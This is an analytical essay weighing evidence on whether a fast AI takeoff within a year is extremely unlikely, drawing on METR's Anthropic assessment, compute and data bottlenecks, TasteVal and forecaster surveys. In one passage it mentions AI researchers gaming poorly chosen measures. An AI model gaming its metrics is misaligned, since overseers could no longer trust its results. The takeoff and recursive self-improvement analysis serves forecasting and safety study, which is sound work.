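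The model also shows how much the tenfold limit depends on rigid assumptions. Tadepalli lets people move to the tasks that AI can't do, and lets plenty of one kind of work partly make up for a shortage of another. With σ now measuring how well one task can replace another, and unlimited AI labour:

largest possible speed-up = (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

If tasks can't replace one another, σ is 0 and automating 90% of them gives a factor of ten. With Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the same formula gives about 370. This is an upper bound because it assumes unlimited AI labour, which no real company would have, but it shows that a few unautomated tasks needn't keep progress near its old pace.

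Tadepalli tests whether recent progress would be fast enough by comparing gains in efficiency and capability with the growth of research staff at leading companies, which has been about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has improved only slightly faster, about 2.5-fold a year. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task (measured in skilled people's working time) that AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli uses the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people.

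These figures give separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must be above 1. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. It also doesn't measure how fast a takeoff would be, because a simulation counts as an explosion if progress eventually keeps accelerating, even if that takes many years.

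The answer depends most on how quickly efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from a study that attributes most past gains to methods that depend on scale and excludes those gains. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for this purpose, because a company with a fixed but enormous stock of chips can still use methods that work only in enormous models, although it can't expect them to become more valuable as its models grow.

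The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and adding it would make an explosion less likely. The model also treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it assumes that people always keep some of the tasks. Dropping either assumption would make an explosion more likely. Some of the growth rates come from different years, which matters because the result is so close to 1.

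Measuring capability by the length of tasks may also miss the work between tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a September 2026 note that people can hand over any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, and that their own role will be the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. On this view, people would still be the bottleneck even if AI could do all the listed tasks. Narayanan's evidence comes from software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

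That is a fair warning about the next year or two, but weaker evidence about AI as capable as skilled people, which by definition can do nearly all cognitive work, including most of the work that connects separate tasks. Nobody has measured how much of this connecting work AI research involves. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would limit progress.

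### Lossy self-improvement

The fullest recent case that friction will prevent a fast takeoff is *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models. Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects friction to reduce the gains from each round of self-improvement, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

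Part of the loss comes from coordination. A researcher who switches from writing code by hand to directing three or four AI agents gains a great deal. Some people can get more done with 30 or 40 agents, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose the same solutions.

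The equation for r accounts for this through λ, which is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Existing estimates of r are based on human researchers, who trained in different places and disagree about what to try. If a million copies of one model duplicate each other's work much more than people do, λ would be lower for them, and r would fall in proportion. An AI company could reduce the overlap by training its agents differently or assigning them different approaches, but nobody knows how well that would work with millions of them.

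Lambert also thinks that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in refining a model after its main training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. People will also still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, so company politics will affect the research.

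Lambert's experience makes his argument worth taking seriously, particularly for the next few years. But he offers few measurements, and several of the frictions he describes depend on people continuing to direct the work. He allows that AI might soon become a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. If it did, companies could also have AI do much of the directing, and the remaining frictions alone would have to hold back the whole workforce.

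### Data and feedback

AI learns from examples, and good examples could run short. Chan and colleagues report that text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are.

Data has mattered a lot so far. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A sceptic could conclude that clever AIs doing research won't achieve much without new human writing.

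Whether AI systems could produce better training data themselves depends on how people have produced it so far. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who ran the study with Jerry Han, says most of the improvement came from filtering text more carefully and generating artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers did that work without expertise in other fields, so AI systems that do research could presumably do it too. The study can't settle this for leading companies, because it used public datasets and models trained with about a millionth of the computing power in Davidson's example. Companies may rely much more on private data from experts.

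In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own training examples. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever worked. This is much harder where checking an answer takes a long time. If each attempt builds on the result of the one before and a check takes ten minutes, a system can make over 50,000 attempts in a year. If a check takes six weeks, as an experiment on living cells might, the system can make eight. If it takes two years, as a clinical trial might, the system can't finish one. Running experiments in parallel gathers more evidence but doesn't make any of them finish sooner.

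An AI could therefore become superhuman at programming within months while still learning medicine at the speed of medical research. The AI would be only narrowly superhuman, and a full takeoff would have to wait unless it could learn enough medicine from existing records or find a way to learn from far fewer trials. Feedback in AI research matters most, because that research can produce better ways of learning everything else.

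In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks AI research is one of the fields where results are easy to check. He compares it with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems but shows little sign of asking the profound new questions that mathematicians value for helping them understand their subject. AI companies mostly care whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, so a system that tried thousands of changes and kept the ones that helped would be enormously valuable to them, even if it never produced a new theory. Patel expects AI that is good at this to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6.

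Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that AI can improve on a measure only after someone has defined it, and that a poorly chosen measure rewards tricks. Wu wrote that "most of the game of making AGI" is turning a fuzzy goal into one AI can pursue without gaming it. This is Goodhart's law again, and the problem is worse when millions of tireless researchers are looking for ways to raise a score.

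In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that researchers already have measures of general progress. They can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements found with one measure also tend to work elsewhere. For example, researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

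*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses prediction error figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample from the company's own code. The error has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Prediction error is easy to track, but it is much harder to know what the faster decline means for the models' ability to do research, or anything else. Lambert similarly complains that models that look more accurate on paper often aren't the ones people find more useful.

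Patel has the stronger argument on whether AI research can proceed at all with such measures, since human researchers have made rapid progress using them. Wu's objection is still a reason not to assume that AI could optimize for them much harder and get proportionally more real progress. Each apparent improvement would need checking against other tests, and sometimes in a full-size model, which takes chips and time.

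### Training time

Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation of AI needed a new training run of that length, at most four generations could follow one another in a year. Ord's work on generation time shows why an intelligence explosion could not then happen within days through successive training runs.

Four generations might be enough for a takeoff within a year, though, because the length of a training run limits how many generations there can be, but not how much each one improves. Researchers can keep working on the next model while the current one trains. If they progressed ten times as fast as today's researchers, each three-month run could include two and a half years' worth of improvements at today's pace. They would have to find those improvements with the old model's abilities, since the new one couldn't be used until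 it finished training.

Companies can also improve an existing model instead of starting again, for example by training it further on problems with checkable answers or giving it better tools. More efficient methods can shorten the main training run too, but any gain used to save time can't also be used to make the model more capable. If training became sixteen times as efficient, a company whose last run took 90 days could train an equally good model in under six. If it used all 90 days, it would get the benefit of a run sixteen times as large. A run of about 22 days would give it the benefit of one four times as large.

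Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like these would limit progress, and that nobody knows how much the workarounds could help.

### Do the obstacles add up?

These obstacles overlap heavily, which weakens the argument that a fast takeoff is extremely unlikely because it has to get past all of them. That argument would be strong if the obstacles were independent, even if none is decisive alone. But suppose AI learned to predict from small, quick experiments how a full-size model would turn out. It would need fewer chips, get faster feedback, and waste fewer three-month runs, so one advance would ease three bottlenecks. Without that advance, all three would probably slow progress together.

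Easing one obstacle can also make another worse. Chips that are running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so adding more AI researchers leaves less computing power for their experiments. It is hard to judge how much the obstacles depend on each other overall, but shared causes seem more important than these trade-offs.

The four bottlenecks and diminishing returns make five obstacles to a fast takeoff. Even if the five were independent, a sceptic would have to give each one a just over 60% chance of stopping a fast takeoff to bring the probability of a fast takeoff down to 1%. If the obstacles overlap, each would need a higher chance.

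These bottlenecks make a takeoff of hours or days very unlikely, because training runs and experiments take too long. But the evidence leaves it uncertain whether they would prevent a takeoff of up to a year, so it doesn't justify calling one extremely unlikely. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for computing power contradict each other. Tadepalli's simulations, which cover diminishing returns and hard tasks together, are about evenly split. AI research has faster feedback than most fields, and there is hardly any evidence on training time.

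Some prominent sceptics say much the same. Ege Erdil, the more doubtful of the two guests in the debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. That figure allows for the possibility that AI won't be capable enough to start an explosion by then, so Erdil's chance of an explosion if AI does become capable enough in time must be at least as high.

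## What measurements at AI companies show, and what forecasters conclude

Most estimates of how a takeoff would go are based on research done by humans rather than AI. By 2026 AI was doing much of the work at the leading companies, so investigators could start to measure whether it was speeding up their progress. Anthropic appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

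### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training runs and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

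The main measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean about five extra weeks of progress over the past year, and 2.9 would mean nearly two extra years.

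When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, which adds the other 0.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

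Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have good reason to trust METR's honesty, because it took no payment from Anthropic, publicly criticised the redactions, and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company. But METR could still have misjudged ambiguous evidence. The published scores are decent evidence that Anthropic sped up, but the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up depends much more on trusting METR's account.

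### Other explanations for the speed-up

A rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method its competitors already used. In 2024 companies began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by rewarding them for correct answers on a very large scale. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast around then. Anthropic's scores show a similar change only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best scores should have ended up rising at about four times the original rate. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once.

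This fits METR's lower figure for the whole industry, and METR itself gives non-AI factors a larger role in late 2025. It doesn't explain the redacted evidence, but outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is. A new training method would raise the rate of progress once, which is consistent with the fairly straight line OpenAI's scores followed after 2024. If AI assistance is responsible, the rate should keep rising as the assistance gets better. A year of scores isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

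Part of Anthropic's gain may also have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that it fits well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of larger models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a jump with no other change, although its public models alone could be read that way.

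Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures of capability across the industry. Two separate straight lines fit three of the measures best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch warns that several other curves also fit individual measures well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

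The newest models score above even the faster trend. The best score on the Epoch index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. A new acceleration would look like this at first, but one or two results above the trend line are common even without one.

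### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

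Several weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term in the loose sense, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

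Both statements could be true. Research usually takes increasing effort to sustain the same pace, because ideas get harder to find. AI might therefore have supplied much of Google DeepMind's extra effort and kept progress from slowing. But the pace held steady rather than accelerating, and a measured index is better evidence about speed than an executive's remark in an interview. Google DeepMind's report is the strongest published evidence that writing most of a company's code with AI needn't make its models improve much faster.

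### From more code to faster research

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Even if engineers were eight times as productive, the models would not improve eight times as fast, because their improvement also depends on things other than engineering.

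Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted parts. Models improve through better software and through larger training runs. If larger runs contribute at the old rate, software has to make up the whole difference:

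required software speed-up = (2 − share of past progress from larger runs) ÷ share from software

If software and larger training runs each supplied half of past progress, software has to improve (2 − ½) ÷ ½ = 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally and each can partly replace the other, so she models research effort as the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Without extra chips, tripling the effort then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses the researchers now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff informally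 estimate that its internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's figure can't confirm METR's doubling because it starts from it, and staff have probably overestimated their productivity before. In April 2026, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated with low confidence that AI was speeding up their work by about 1.55 times, well short of the fourfold gain they reported. If staff still overestimate by the same proportion, the twelvefold figure falls to about 4.7. Software would then improve about 2.2 times as fast (√4.7 ≈ 2.2), and the models about 1.6 times as fast if software supplies half of progress. That is within METR's range but noticeably below its central estimate.

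By the same formula, Redwood's figure for April means that AI sped up the models' overall progress by only about 12%. For AI to have doubled progress by October, its help must have become far more valuable within six months. That may have happened, since Anthropic's models improved a great deal in that time. Otherwise, either something other than AI's help explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks, or a square root is the wrong way to combine labour and chips.

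### Choosing experiments

An AI that chose better experiments would need fewer of them, which would ease the shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. In each of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, the model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

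Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same programming assistant and the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They scored models by how much less computing they needed to match the expert's final result. A model that needed 20 hours of chip time when the expert took 40 would score 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

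The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored how much computing the models used and compared only the quality of their final results, they found no acceleration, with quality doubling every 14.6 months throughout. If both trends continued for a year, the best model would become about 16 times as efficient with experiments, but its final results would be only about 1.8 times as good.

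AI that reaches an expert's result in a fraction of the time could greatly speed up a company's existing research. But getting far beyond what experts can do also requires better results than theirs, and the quality of AI's results has improved much more slowly than its speed.

The models also had a limited kind of creativity. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI to classify 540 of the models' solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the test doesn't show that models are less inventive than people, and it provides little evidence about whether AI could come up with something like the transformer.

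Real research also rarely has such a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half, though this was too few tasks for the drop to be statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best experts at recognising when an apparent improvement was luck. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can beat experts at planning small, quick experiments, but weaker evidence about large training runs or deciding which problems are worth working on.

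### What one doubling can tell us

Suppose METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Better models might then speed up research again, but after the same doubling, the pace could either level off or keep accelerating, depending on the size of later gains. If each rise in the pace is half as large as the one before, the pace goes from 2 times the old rate to 2.5, then 2.75, and never reaches 3. If each rise is one and a half times as large as the one before, the pace goes from 2 to 3.5, 5.75 and then 9.1, and acceleration continues until something else stops it.

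Even the first, weaker loop could produce a fast takeoff. At 2.75 times the old pace, a company would make 33 months' worth of progress in a year, which might be enough to go from human-level to superhuman AI. But the stronger loop could take longer than a year if its rises came far apart. A measured doubling therefore doesn't show whether a fast takeoff will happen, although it gives more reason to expect one than a year of no change would.

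In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought. They provide less evidence about the second, because a shortage of computing power might still hold research back later. The findings made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

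Davidson argues that the doubling already rules out the most severe forecasts of a computing bottleneck. For example, if labour and computing power have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort while computing power stays fixed. If software is improving 2.5 times as fast, that ceiling looks too low. But Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, so the past year is only an indirect test of what would happen in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

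Cotra is more alarmed, and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a reason to take a very fast takeoff seriously, but the conclusion depends mostly on the acceleration compounding, and nobody has yet measured a second doubling that resulted from the first.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts about takeoff often concern different events, even when they sound comparable. Patel, for instance, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. The new forecast is about dates, so it is compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff.

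Erdil's estimate of about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is closer to a forecast of a fast takeoff. That 20% already accounts for the chance that AI won't be capable enough to start an explosion in time. If Erdil thought there was a 40% chance that it would be, the chance of an explosion once AI was capable enough would be 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, so someone can give an early explosion a substantial chance and still think a much later date is more likely.

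Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into the AI Futures Model, a published model of AI progress. It estimates the chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement alone is enough to keep progress accelerating after AI has automated programming. Using the recent TasteVal trend raised that estimate from 51% to 88% and moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that skill at planning small experiments on one chip improves at the same rate as skill at planning the experiments that matter to leading companies.

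Surveys have asked more directly about speed after human level, though the best-known ones are old. In a 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers then estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of that point. The median answer was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. In a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Just over half of the respondents thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct.

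| Forecast | What it is a chance of | Chance given |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| AI Futures Model with the TasteVal trend, 2026 | Better research judgement alone sustaining an acceleration, once AI has automated programming | 88% |
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of human level | 10% (median) |
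| AI researchers, 2023 | Technological progress over ten times as fast within five years, once AI does nearly all research | Even odds or better, according to just over half |

None of the figures in the table is below 1%. The 2016 survey comes closest to the question of a one-year takeoff. If the median researcher's 10% were spread evenly over the two years, the first year's chance would be about 5%, which is unlikely but not extremely unlikely. But about a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, so the view that a fast takeoff is extremely unlikely had real support in the field in 2016. The 2023 survey can't show how much of that support remains, because its lowest option covered 0 to 20%.

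These numbers don't show that a fast takeoff is likely, either. People who publish forecasts about intelligence explosions often already take the idea seriously, and researchers who build AI have no special record of predicting it. Forecasters have also misjudged much simpler questions. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. An error of that size over a single year is a reason to hesitate before putting the chance of a fast takeoff at 1% or 99%.

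## Whether a fast takeoff is an extraordinary claim, and who must show what before acting

People disagree about the chance of a fast takeoff partly because they start from different probabilities, and better measurements won't settle which starting probability is right. Anyone who regards a fast takeoff as an extraordinary claim starts with a very low probability and needs extraordinary evidence to raise it. Companies and governments have to make decisions before the disagreement ends, and it can take much less evidence to justify a precaution than to justify believing that a fast takeoff will happen.

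### Thorstad on extraordinary claims

Thorstad begins the case against the singularity hypothesis with the size of the claim. The hypothesis is that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by about as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Believers usually expect growth on that scale to happen much sooner than that.

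Because hardly anything grows so fast for so long, Thorstad gives the hypothesis a low prior probability and asks its advocates for "many excellent reasons" to believe it. They can't meet this burden by showing that such growth is physically possible, that our evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations point towards it. Until they offer stronger reasons, Thorstad recommends low credence. Harris, summarising the argument, changes this to "very low".

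This is a reasonable way to treat the singularity hypothesis, but a fast takeoff requires only that AI become far better than the best human experts within about a year. AI doesn't have to become a thousand times as intelligent as they are, and its progress doesn't have to keep accelerating, since a steady pace ten times the old one might be enough. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance, and thinks that one takeoff in twenty would continue until people were like mice compared with AI, gives the larger claim only a 0.5% chance. They can agree with Thorstad that the larger claim is extraordinary and still take a fast takeoff seriously.

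Thorstad leaves room for this. A footnote separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which Thorstad considers highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

In the discussion under Harris's summary, one reader asked why the growth has to be sustained when a few days of it might be enough. The answer was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but wasn't a break in history. The rejoinder was that the break comes when people stop being the smartest agents in the world, whatever growth does afterwards. The rejoinder seems right about takeoff speed, because growth has to last only until AI is superhuman.

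### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, answered a similar objection in 2021. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he estimated the chance of AI that can automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky admits that his first reaction to such numbers, like many people's, was that they are too wild to be true.

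Karnofsky thinks this reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder tells you her startup will be the next Google, you think of the huge number of startups that weren't. That gives you a starting probability, and she has to explain what makes hers different. Karnofsky accepts this method, applies several versions of it to AI, and argues that none justifies dismissing his forecasts.

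The harshest version of the argument bases the starting probability on the number of centuries. Karnofsky claimed a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history. If there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, the chance that a randomly picked century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He argues for a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000, because technological civilisation is very young and people living near its beginning are more likely than most to see its turning points. He concedes that this is still around a hundred times too low for his claim. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, he needs evidence about 176 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from 1 in 100,000, he would need a factor of about 17,600.

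Another version, related to Laplace's rule of succession, is based only on how long people have been trying to build AI. Laplace's rule predicts a coin's next toss from the earlier ones. If the attempt began in 1956 and each year without success counts as one failure, then after 65 failures the rule gives a 1 in 67 chance of success in the following year, and about a 19% chance over the following fifteen. An Open Philanthropy report used a more careful version and got 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Those are lower than Karnofsky's own figures, but raising 20% to two thirds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 8.

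Little of this carries over to takeoff speed. Counting years of failure helps to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but to estimate takeoff speed the same way, we would have to count takeoffs, and there haven't been any. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half, but that number comes from the rule's assumptions and is not evidence about AI.

Karnofsky's remaining argument about starting points is more relevant. Some people object that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and that the world doesn't change as fast as transformative AI would change it. Karnofsky finds this reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But he replies that growth looks much less steady over thousands of years than over two hundred. The two sides disagree about which part of the past to compare the future with.

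### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar to the one they are trying to predict. The choice of class can affect the prediction more than any later step. A fast takeoff has at least four candidate classes, and they lead to different predictions.

Technologies usually improve steadily. After computer chess passed the best human player in 2006, the top program gained an average of about 47 rating points a year. A program evenly matched with the champion would, after gaining 47 points, score about 57% against him on average, which is a small advantage. If AI research progresses like computer chess, AI won't go from human level to far beyond it in a year. The obvious objection is that people did nearly all the work of improving chess programs.

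**Sudden jumps.** AI Impacts, which compiled those chess records, also searched the history of technology for jumps. It examined several dozen trends and, in results published in 2020, reported ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, judged by the earlier pace. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 cut the time needed to send a short message across the ocean from more than a week to a few hours. Another was the first nuclear weapons, which had thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives.

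Ten is a small number for so many trends over such long periods, and the true rate is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends in which they expected to find jumps. Someone who expects a single insight to produce superhuman AI overnight is therefore expecting a rare kind of event. But a fast takeoff can also be smooth, and a study of jumps can't show how often that happens.

**Long-run growth.** In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared estimates of world population over a million years with a simple model. In the model, more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so growth should speed up as the population rises, and for most of history it did. Kremer also found a natural experiment in the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut the world into regions that could no longer share inventions. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa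 together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the people had died out.

Robin Hanson described the same history in 2000 as a series of growth modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming sped growth up about 250-fold, and industry about 60-fold. Another speedup of that size would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months.

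Kremer's loop resembles the one proposed for AI, with AI researchers in place of people. Karnofsky cites a projection of the long-run trend in which economic growth explodes between 2043 and 2065, although he warns against relying on it. A commenter on Harris's summary goes further and calls accelerating growth one of the more robust patterns in world history. On this view, predicting that the pattern will continue isn't extraordinary, and a large rise in intelligence alongside it would be "kind of boring".

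The long-run history of growth is good evidence that the pace of change can change, but much weaker evidence for a takeoff within a year. Population figures for most of the past million years are educated guesses, growth has been fairly stable for about two centuries, and Hanson's pattern rests on only two transitions, to farming and to industry. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took generations. These transitions were short only compared with the doubling times before them, and by that standard a ten-year transition would fit the pattern as well as a ten-month one.

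**Recent AI.** In 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that take an expert seconds. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can now do tasks that take hours to days. Going from thirty seconds to eight hours in about three years is a 960-fold increase. Nobody knows how task length relates to intelligence, but someone who starts from this record won't find another year of dramatic change hard to believe.

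We have no rule for choosing the right class, so it makes sense to give each some weight. The figures in this table are invented, and they leave out sudden jumps because a fast takeoff can happen without one.

| Reference class | Weight | Chance of a fast takeoff if this class is the right guide | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most technologies | 70% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| Long-run growth | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
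| Recent AI | 15% | 25% | 3.75% |

The total is about 6%, even though this person thinks the most sceptical class is probably the right one. If the chances in the third column stay the same and the remaining weight is split equally between the other two classes, they would have to be more than 97% sure of the sceptical class to start below 1%. That much confidence is hard to justify, because AI that does research differs from most technologies in the respect that matters here. These classes also don't justify starting above even odds.

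A starting probability of a few percent, or even 20%, therefore seems more defensible than one in a thousand. Sceptics still have an advantage at 5%, because reaching even odds from there takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. But calling the claim extraordinary isn't enough to show that a fast takeoff is extremely unlikely.

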